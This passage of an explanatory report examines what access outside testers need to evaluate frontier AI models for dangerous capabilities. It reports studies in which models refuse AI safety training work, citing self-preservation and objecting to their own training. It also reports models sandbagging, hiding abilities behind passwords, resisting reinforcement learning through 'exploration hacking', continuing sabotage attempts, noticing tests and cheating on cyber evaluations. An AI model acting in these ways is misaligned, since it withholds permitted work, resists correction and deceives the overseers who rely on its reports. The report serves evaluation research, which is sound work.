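Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they suggest for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data, token probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed account of the developer's evaluation methods. They suggest it for models with significant jumps in capability, and consider it clearly feasible for companies today. AL3 adds gradients, full access to activations and filters, custom training objectives and comprehensive information. They suggest it for step changes in capability or when the decision to deploy depends on the results. They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, though this is their own reading.

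AL1, the lowest access level, still includes a helpful-only version of the model, its full reasoning, the ability to switch filters off and at least 20 business days for testing. The groups that tested Gemini Ultra had only a safety-tuned version, so their access fell below AL1.

The scheme's weak point is its short minimum testing times. AL2 has the same 20-day minimum as AL1, and AL3 requires only more than 20 days. A team with fine-tuning access under AL2 could therefore spend most of its time getting the training to work.

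*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) rates audits by how much confidence their conclusions warrant, rather than by how much access the auditors had. Its four assurance levels run from a limited check lasting a few weeks to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were determined to cheat. The paper considers the highest level infeasible today. At the lowest level, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of API access, that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit cannot detect abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, and the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The assurance levels are therefore more useful for interpreting a result than for negotiating a test, where the access levels are more useful.

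### Hard cases

A model with its filters off is still safety-tuned if it keeps its trained refusals. OpenAI treated the filters and the model version as separate choices when SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints and a "railfree" version, all with the biological content filters disabled. The name "railfree" suggests that this version has fewer trained refusals. If a report mentioned only the disabled filters, readers would not know which version produced the score.

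A helpful-only model may still decline some tasks. The term describes how the developer trained the model and doesn't guarantee how it will behave. It may have learned to refuse from text in its pretraining data, or from examples meant to teach it something else, so the tester has to count its refusals. The tester can then report two scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting them as successes. If the scores are far apart, the tester needs a better version of the model or permission to train the refusals away.

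A fine-tuning interface may also screen the training data. If it rejects examples that involve breaking into computers, the tester can't train the model on solved capture-the-flag exercises, which was her main reason for wanting access. Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning in their grey-box category, so a screened interface doesn't meet their definition. A screened interface is still worth testing if the developer plans to offer the same one to customers. The tester can find out whether harmless-looking data gets past the screen and weakens the model's refusals, which tests the safeguards rather than the model's capabilities.

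The hardest case to classify is a developer that does the fine-tuning itself, to the tester's specification. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for tests in general, in which auditors develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones. Having the developer do the fine-tuning keeps the weights secure and gives the work to people who already know which settings suit the model. It could produce a stronger test than an outsider would manage alone in a month.

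When a developer runs the fine-tuning for testers, whether this counts as "fine-tuning access" depends on how much control the testers keep. They should be able to choose the data, see how the training went, query the resulting model themselves and ask for another attempt. If the developer trains the model once and reports only a score, testers can't tell whether a low score reflects a missing ability or a bad training run, and they have to trust the company whose model they are testing. The developer also sees their training data, which may reveal what they plan to test. A developer that runs the training can both observe and influence the tests, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure environments in which the company can do neither.

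## What a failure to find a dangerous capability proves

Suppose a new model solves none of a tester's capture-the-flag exercises. The developer would like to conclude that the model is safe to release, at least as far as cyberattacks are concerned. That conclusion assumes that the model did not refuse the exercises, that it tried to solve them, that the tester was at least as good at getting results out of it as anyone who might misuse it, and that the exercises covered the attacks people are worried about. If any of these assumptions is false, a dangerous model could still have scored zero.

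Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for the claim that a model could not do something harmful even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works one out for cyberattacks and distinguishes it from a control argument, which is the claim that the model could not do the harmful thing with its existing safeguards in place. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were relying mainly on inability arguments at the time. A score of zero from a safety-tuned model doesn't support an inability argument by itself, because a safeguard was operating during the test.

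In its version of the argument, *Safety Cases* (2024) requires that the model fail the test tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that there be reason to think fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities in question. Neither ARC, when it tested GPT-4, nor Google's outside testers could have met this standard, because they had no fine-tuning access.

### The model did not refuse

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what refusals do to a score. A tester has 100 exercises. The model refuses 60% of them and solves 50% of those it attempts, so it attempts 40 and solves 20:

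measured score = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate on attempted tasks = 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%

If the tester can recognise the refusals in the transcripts, she can leave them out and report 50%. But this assumes that the refused exercises were about as hard as the others. They may have been harder or easier, because a model is more likely to refuse whatever looks most like a real attack. If the model had attempted every exercise, it could have scored anywhere from 20% (failing all 60 it refused) to 80% (solving all 60).

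If a helpful-only version refused only four of 100 exercises and solved half of the rest, it would score 48%. Fine-tuning on solved exercises could remove the remaining refusals, but it might also raise the score above 50%.

UK AISI met many refusals in a different kind of test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another AI model played the user and made up the tools' output. In a typical task, the assistant had to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and sometimes that model was the assistant itself.

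The institute found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few transcripts, but staff checked a sample and judged them all to be false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work. They objected mainly to the purpose of the research, sometimes stating that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances. They also objected to taking part in their own training. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

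When the model being tested openly refused a task, the institute couldn't observe whether it would have secretly done the task badly if it had taken part. The institute could recover some of these cases. The model playing the user could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. In runs without a user, automatic reminders told the tested model to continue, and it sometimes did so after two or three. How much the institute observed therefore depended partly on how many times its software tried again after a refusal.

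The study measured how models tend to behave rather than their capabilities. In a capability test, a refusal is only a gap in the data, but here it was also a result, because willingness to help with safety research is part of how a model behaves. The study found no sabotage, but this doesn't show that the models were unable to sabotage the work.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* later reported almost no refusals from Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and again no spontaneous sabotage. This result is better evidence than the earlier one in at least one respect, because the models did the tasks.

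### The model tried

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that dangerous-capability evaluations assume the model is doing the task as well as it can. A tester can usually see an open refusal in the transcript, but an attempt below the model's ability may look just like a real inability to do the task. The model may be cautious because of safety fine-tuning and give a vague answer where it knows a precise one, or it may be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

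To sandbag only on tests, a model would have to notice that it was being tested. In the sabotage study, the early version of Opus 4.5 raised this possibility in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Models that raised the possibility didn't necessarily act on it, and often went on to do the task. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't notice.

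A helpful-only model should be less cautious, but it could still underperform on purpose, since refusal training is not the only possible cause. Fine-tuning on correct solutions is a more direct remedy, and experiments have tried it on models trained to underperform. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a limit of this method, which is that testers can train only on examples they have. They could bring out a model's skill at finding known kinds of software flaw this way, but not its skill at finding a kind that nobody has discovered.

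### The testers were at least as good as the misuser

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test that finds no dangerous abilities can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding them. Their main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common programming error that lets an attacker write to memory they shouldn't be able to reach. The model originally exploited 5% of them. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

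Nobody had fine-tuned the model between the two tests. A tester with a helpful-only model, or even full fine-tuning access, could have made the same mistake with poor tools. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They acknowledge that this matters less for misuse, where testers need to consider only what people could get the model to do, not everything it might be able to do.

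The testers therefore have to outdo a particular kind of attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think they can probably do better than amateurs but might not match a state, which can spend far more and keeps its abilities secret. A safety-tuned model puts the testers at a disadvantage even against amateurs, because they may spend most of a short testing window looking for a jailbreak, while after release thousands of users can look for one and share what they find. With a helpful-only model, the testers don't have to look for a jailbreak.

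The developer's own staff may also be better than outside testers at eliciting a model's capabilities. A commenter on AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that someone at one of the companies had called outside evaluators very slow and said the company was far better at this. The claim is second-hand, and the commenter didn't name the company. If it's true, outsiders' failure to find a dangerous capability adds little to what the company already knows, unless the company gives them the tools and settings it used.

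### The tasks covered the threat

More access to a model helps least when testers have left out the task that matters. Goemans and colleagues define each threat by an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Testers then choose stand-in tasks and must explain why they think success on these tasks predicts success in the real attack.

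Nobody can test every attack, so Goemans and colleagues start with those that demand the least skill. They reason that if the model can't help with these, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. AISI found that a model can be weak in one area of cybersecurity and strong in another, which gives some reason to doubt this. Goemans and colleagues also accept that testers may not be able to foresee new types of attack, so they recommend monitoring after release.

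Tests may also fail to keep up with the models. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) examines this with a theoretical model in which the tests' detection rate suddenly drops to 0.1 above a certain level of capability. In the worse of two scenarios, the testers have a 40% chance of never noticing that a system has crossed the danger threshold.

UK AISI's later sabotage tests show how much the choice of task can matter. Claude Mythos Preview never started sabotaging research on its own in the original scenarios. The institute then gave it tasks in which the record of earlier work already contained the start of a sabotage attempt, and it actively continued the attempt 7% of the time. Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. A model may not meet such a situation in real use, so the 7% doesn't predict how often sabotage would occur. But if the institute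 had run only the original scenarios, it would not have known about this behaviour.

### What a clean result does to the odds

Doubts about these premises don't make a clean result worthless. What it is worth depends on how often the test would miss a capability that the model has. The calculation is the same as for a sensor that fails to detect a target, for which *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives the formula. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability. Let m be the probability that the test misses it if it's there, and f the probability that the test finds it when it isn't. Then:

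P(capability, given a clean result) = m × p / [m × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer starts with a 30% probability that the model has the dangerous capability, and that the test never gives a false alarm, so f is zero. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability. A test that misses it 60% of the time would pass 180 of these, along with all 700 models that lack it. Of the 880 models that pass, 180, or about 20%, would have the capability.

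| Chance of missing a real capability | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Probability that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 | 880 | about 20% |
| 30% | 90 | 790 | about 11% |
| 10% | 30 | 730 | about 4% |

A developer that finds nothing with the weakest of these tests can lower its estimate of the probability that the model has the capability from 30% to 20%, which is some reassurance but not much. The three rows can't be assigned to safety-tuned, helpful-only and fine-tuning access, because the real rates differ between models and abilities, and testers rarely know them. Even 4% may not be low enough, depending on how much harm the capability could do.

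Repeating a weak test may not help. If each of two runs independently had a 60% chance of missing the capability, both would miss it 36% of the time, and two clean results would lower the probability that the model has the capability to about 13%. But if the model failed the tasks because it was trained to refuse them, it would probably refuse again, and the second clean result would add almost no evidence.

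*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research lab of a security company, calculates how strong the evidence is when a model produces no harmful output in a series of independent trials. Finding none in 520 prompts hardly helps distinguish a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. A person who thought there was a 30% chance of having the worse model would still think it about 25% likely. The evidence is much stronger for more common harms. A model that produced harmful output once in 100 prompts would have less than a 5% chance of producing none in 299 prompts.

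Kaur also shows that a good elicitation method can provide more evidence than a large number of prompts. Suppose a method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure of this method is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison above, and would reduce a 30% probability that the model is dangerous to about 5%. A method that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, however high its success rate.

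Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic, arguing that a failure to elicit a capability isn't, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. They are right when nobody knows how often the test misses a capability, which is usually the case. Kaur's calculations show that a failure can sometimes be strong evidence, at least for common harms. A success is much easier to interpret, because a model that breaks into the practice machine without cheating has the skill to do so, whatever access the tester had.

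### Matching the access to the threat

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes capability evaluations as tests of what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. The access a tester needs therefore depends on which actor she is standing in for.

A tester with a helpful-only model and no filters can stand in for an ordinary user who has found a very good jailbreak for the finished product, which has refusals and filters. Stein-Perlman's *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends this access as the minimum for outside evaluators and treats fine-tuning as a bonus. That seems reasonable if nobody outside the company will ever be able to fine-tune the model.

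A customer who is allowed to fine-tune the model can do more, including teaching it skills that the helpful-only version lacks. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable in this case and give the example of GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service. The tester should have at least the fine-tuning interface that customers will get, with the same checks on training data, and enough time to try what a determined customer would try.

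Someone who steals the weights faces no filters, no checks on training data and no company that could close the account, and can take as long as necessary. Against this threat, a clean result from a safety-tuned model is very weak evidence, and the tester needs unrestricted fine-tuning access. Even then, she has no advantage over the thief, who can do everything she can. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that if a developer's safety argument depends on testers having access that attackers lack, it also depends on nobody stealing the weights. The same problem arises when a developer publishes the weights.

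A test just before release comes too late to cover the developer's own use of the model, because staff may already have run it for months, perhaps in a helpful-only version. For this reason, Stein-Perlman wanted some evaluations during training and before internal use. If the worry is that the model might act against its developer's intentions, there is also no human attacker whose skill the testers can try to exceed. The model might use abilities that no tester had managed to bring out, and it might behave well only because it had recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a model may recognise a test without writing that down in its reasoning.

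Fine-tuning a model on a task helps show what it can do, but would not settle what it will do when nobody is checking. Anthropic concluded, with only moderate confidence, that Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current capability evaluations don't strongly support the claims such conclusions rest on.

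### Switching off each safeguard or defending it

Under Stein-Perlman's rule, a developer should either switch off each safeguard for the test or defend it as part of the case for safety. The rule covers refusal training as well as filters. A developer that leaves refusals in place would have to claim that users can't effectively jailbreak the released product. Otherwise, he argued, the refusals only stop the bioengineers recruited to test the model from finding abilities that a sophisticated attacker could still reach.

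Under this rule, a developer has to choose between the inability and control arguments that Goemans and colleagues distinguish. If the model still fails with its safeguards disabled, the developer has evidence of inability. If the developer keeps the safeguards on, it is making a control argument and needs evidence that they work. The universal jailbreak that UK AISI's experts found for GPT-5.5 would have defeated a control argument for the version they tested. The rule could also cover the restriction that stops customers from fine-tuning a closed model. This is also a safeguard, so a developer can either lift it during testing or provide evidence that it works.

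Developers can object that results from a fine-tuned model overstate the risk of a closed product. The capture-the-flag tester might train a model on hundreds of solved exercises and then find that it can break into a practice network. No customer could do that training, and it may have taught the model the skill. Someone who could put together the training examples for a serious attack might also know enough to carry it out without the model. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model built into an application with filters and an interface, and notes that one model can underlie systems with very different risks.

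The objection is correct about what the score describes, and a developer shouldn't have to treat the score as a forecast of what the public will do with the product. But someone could steal the closed product's weights, and the company may later offer fine-tuning. Testers can address the objection by reporting the scores separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety-tuned model solves 10% of the exercises, the helpful-only version 45% and the fine-tuned version 55%. Then the safety-tuned model already has most of the ability but refuses to use it, and a good jailbreak could let anyone use it. If the scores were 10%, 12% and 55%, jailbreaks would matter much less, and the developer should worry mainly about theft and about customers who can fine-tune.

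The safety-tuned model with its filters on is the right one for testing safeguards, because a helpful-only model has no trained refusals to attack and a fine-tuned one may have lost them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, says risk assessments usually have separate stages for capabilities and mitigations, and considers outside assessments useful in both. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results from before and after adding safeguards, and finds that most report only one or the other.

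Testers of safeguards need the exact configuration that the public will use, because a change to the system prompt or filter may let users get past the refusals. As in a capability test, the testers must also be at least as skilled as the attackers. If a team finds no jailbreak in a week, the developer learns only that one is hard to find in a week, and the public can keep looking for as long as the product is on sale.

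## What experiments show about fine-tuning in tests

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation by removing trained refusals, bringing out an ability the model has but doesn't show, or teaching it something it couldn't do before. Testers need to know which of these happened, because a jailbreak may bring out an ability the model already has but can't teach it a new one.

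A model's score after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the training recovered an ability or taught a new one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt asking the model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but one containing a French dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the skill. Nobody can try every prompt on an ordinary model, so researchers have built models in which they hid abilities themselves, so that they know how much there is to find.

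### Removing refusals

Fine-tuning can remove nearly all of a model's trained refusals without much loss of ability. OpenAI measured how this affects test scores before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, because anyone could fine-tune the model after that. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, imitating an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing.

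The safety-tuned model scored zero on a biology test covering the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The original model never refused the cyber exercises, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove there.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a web browser. A tester with a helpful-only model and a browser could probably have found much of that improvement without any training, although the team had also trained the model to browse better.

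### Recovering a hidden ability

To study hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Someone without the password sees only the weak performance. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the password and compared the results with the scores the models got when given it. Most of the models had about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions.

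On tasks that need a long answer, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

Poor demonstrations worked less well, however many there were. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the trained model outperformed that model but scored lower than it did when given the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and argue that their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test. Testers who have to write their own demonstrations of a difficult cyberattack may also fail to bring out a model's full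 ability.

Hofstätter and colleagues later compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tried prompts containing worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers. The methods using fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

In these experiments the researchers knew that the models were hiding something. UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team built five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming, and on which tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three hid nothing. The red team also gave some models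 odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing Cedar and wrongly flagging all three models that were not hiding any ability. Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model so closely that the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Prompts were no more reliable, because they often raised the scores of models that were not hiding ability by as much as the scores of those that were. One of the wrongly flagged models was a small public model padded with layers that did nothing. The team was suspicious because it expected a model of the padded size to do better.

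With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune, the team trained each model on a single correct demonstration of a test task. Cedar's scores rose sharply, roughly in line with how much it had been underperforming, and the team correctly identified it. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, which use tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training for such tasks. When the researchers ran that training after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, so the team would probably have identified Oak with more time.

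Some models that were not sandbagging also improved after training. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so it remained under suspicion. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. A tester can estimate what a model can do without knowing whether its low score came from sandbagging or an awkward prompt, but she would need to know this to judge whether the model was deceiving her.

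The game also tested whether removing refusals is enough to reveal a hidden ability. The blue team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but hidden performance didn't return, and scores on most tasks got worse. Similar training had worked in earlier studies, including Hofstätter's, but those studies often used training material much closer to the tests. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training a model only against open refusals could lead it to underperform covertly instead. A helpful-only model may therefore still have a hidden ability, even if it answers every question.

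It also matters which tasks a tester trains on. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training it on one task usually improved it on others. Training on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. Oak hid a single skill, and training it on other tasks did almost nothing to reveal it. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even those with different passwords, but that training on subjects that had never been locked had little effect. A tester who trains a model on harmless programming exercises can't assume the training has also revealed a hidden skill at cyberattacks.

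### Knowledge that a developer has tried to remove

A model may also fail a test because its developer tried to remove the knowledge being tested, which is called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared ways of recovering such knowledge. They used eight methods to suppress biology knowledge with potentially dangerous uses in Llama 3 8B, a small public model, and tested 65 versions. On each version they tried five attacks that searched for effective prompts and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

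The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions on this knowledge that some of the models answered correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
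| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, even though most of it could still be recovered. The tamper-resistant model held up much better, but it often struggled to write fluently, so a developer could hardly have released it.

In Che and colleagues' experiments, a single adjustment to the weights raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, which could have taught the models the subject again. But a model could hardly learn much biology from one adjustment, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

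On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. UK AISI then contributed its own prompt attack and kept the details from most of the research team. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 versions. This made fine-tuning a good way to estimate what an unfamiliar jailbreak might extract, but the expert attack got more on the other five versions.

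### When nobody can write a demonstration

A tester who can recognise success but can't demonstrate it has to rely on reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training signal for each attempt depends on how its reward compares with the group's average:

signal for attempt i ∝ r(i) − average r

Suppose a model attempts a capture-the-flag exercise eight times and scores 1 point for a correct flag. If one attempt succeeds, the average score is 0.125. Each attempt's training signal is its score minus that average. The successful attempt gets +0.875, so training makes it more likely, while each failure gets −0.125. If all eight attempts fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the exercise.

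Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model so poor at the subject that there were few correct answers to reinforce. Training first on some demonstrations of middling quality often helped.

A model could also exploit this by deliberately avoiding actions that would earn a reward, which Jang and colleagues call "exploration hacking". They trained models to avoid success on either biosecurity or AI research tasks while performing normally elsewhere. These models resisted reinforcement learning, whereas most of Greenblatt's did not. The difference may arise because Greenblatt's models had learned to imitate a weaker model, which sometimes succeeds, while Jang's had learned a deliberate strategy for failing.

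Fine-tuning on harmless examples of correct work quickly recovered the suppressed abilities in Jang's models. Monitors that read the models' reasoning or actions could also detect the suppression. When Jang and colleagues gave leading models enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about holding back, and did so more often when they had picked up the information indirectly from their surroundings. The models acted on this reasoning less often than they produced it.

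Testers could therefore miss some abilities if their fine-tuning access covers only one kind of training. Rewarding success may fail to bring out an ability that a few demonstrations would reveal. Training on demonstrations is limited by the examples the testers have, and this limit will probably matter more as models become more capable than the people testing them.

### Teaching a new skill

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that fine-tuning can add little to a model that has already had a lot of training. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag exercises at high-school, college and unclassified levels, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test. Its score on those rose by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints.

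Most of the observed failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with cybersecurity. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work on its own, so more exercises in the same style didn't fix these habits. Browsing the web also helped much less here than in biology. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

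OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even robust fine-tuning didn't bring the larger model up to the company's "High" level of risk in either field. That conclusion applies only to the training OpenAI tried. The exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate tools could have improved the results.

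Fine-tuning may teach a model more if the developer kept dangerous material out of its original training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering worked in protein models with public weights but might not withstand fine-tuning. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. This suggests that putting the missing material back wouldn't have helped an attacker much, although Wallace and colleagues don't rule out that it would have.

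### Training too close to the test

The more closely the training material resembles the test, the more likely fine-tuning is to overstate what a model can do. In an extreme example from Taylor and colleagues' game, one test was tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always responded in the same way. After training on one winning match, most of the models won almost every time because they could repeat the same moves. Their scores were therefore very weak evidence of how well they could play against other opponents.

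Oak's result is harder to interpret. The password raised its capture-the-flag score by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. If the password revealed all of Oak's ability, more than 20 points came from something the training added, such as familiarity with the format of the exercises. The password may instead have left some ability hidden. Either way, a tester who took the whole gain as evidence of sandbagging would have overestimated how much Oak was hiding.

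Testers can also inflate a score by choosing the best of several versions. The blue team saved each model at many points during training and kept the version that improved most on the test. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% and the test has 100 questions. Chance will typically move its score by about 5 points in either direction. If a tester takes ten independent scores and reports the highest, the reported score will average nearly 58%, even though the model hasn't improved. Versions from the same training run are similar, so the inflation would usually be smaller in practice, but it could account for part of a 10-point gain.

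Wallace and colleagues took more precautions. They used a separate set of exercises to decide when to stop training, and they didn't report the fine-tuned model's scores on the high-school and college exercises because it had trained on them. They also blocked both websites that contained solutions and pages that mentioned the correct flags. They found a small, uncertain gain, which is more informative than a large gain on exercises the model had already seen.

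Reinforcement learning adds another risk, because a model rewarded for submitting the correct flag may learn to find it without breaking into anything. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers should therefore read the transcripts of successful attempts as well as failed ones, especially after training that rewards success.

### Larger budgets, better tools and working tests

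A model can also fail because the tester stops it too soon. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, including those used for reasoning and for reading the output of its tools. In March 2026, UK AISI and the AI security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need high token limits to see what recent models can do.

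The institute extended this work in a July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*. On its narrower cyber tasks, success rose steadily as the token budget grew. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. Software engineering scores rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

Long tasks suffer most from a small budget. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any model had needed for each task with how long the task would take a skilled person. The relationship was roughly:

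tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that would take a person ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, without any fine-tuning in between. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget could increasingly understate what new models can do. Over the past year, the trend in the time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

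Larger budgets don't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model's score stopped rising within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by testing whether an attack succeeds. Wallace and colleagues found that having gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and choosing its most common answer didn't improve its scores. In their cyber tests, they tried further methods, such as letting the model choose between several possible next steps, but none added more than four points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of the exercises at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk detection on a live network.

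METR (2026) similarly says that testers can simply report the score if extra spending barely changes it, but need a measure that accounts for spending if the score is still rising when they stop. AISI likewise treats a score that is still rising as a lower bound, and wants evaluations to report how performance changes with the budget.

This can be expensive, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) noted. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes an evaluation with five runs of each of 107 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per run. A model that used its full budget on every run would use almost 27 billion tokens. The paper finds that 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens are enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. But it is hard to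 predict which new tasks a new model will solve, and those tasks matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

Other improvements require far fewer resources. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on buffer overflows, for example, came from better software alone. AISI has also warned that bugs in a test can make a model look less capable than it is. Its paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use among the problems found in 6,390 transcripts from automated tests. A tester with a broken command line will gain more from repairing it than from training the model.

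AISI's briefing doesn't compare these gains with what fine-tuning would have achieved on the same tasks. The two methods mostly address different causes of failure. Extra tokens are little use to a model that refuses the task or deliberately fails it, and training may not help a model that is still making progress when its token budget runs out. A tester who can't fine-tune should at least try a much larger budget, if the developer's usage limits allow it. A tester who can fine-tune should also give the fine-tuned model a large budget, or she may wrongly conclude that the training had no effect.

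### From constructed models to real ones

Most of the evidence that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities comes from models that researchers designed to hide them. Greenblatt and colleagues used such models partly because they knew of only a few cases where testers later found an ability that an ordinary model had hidden.

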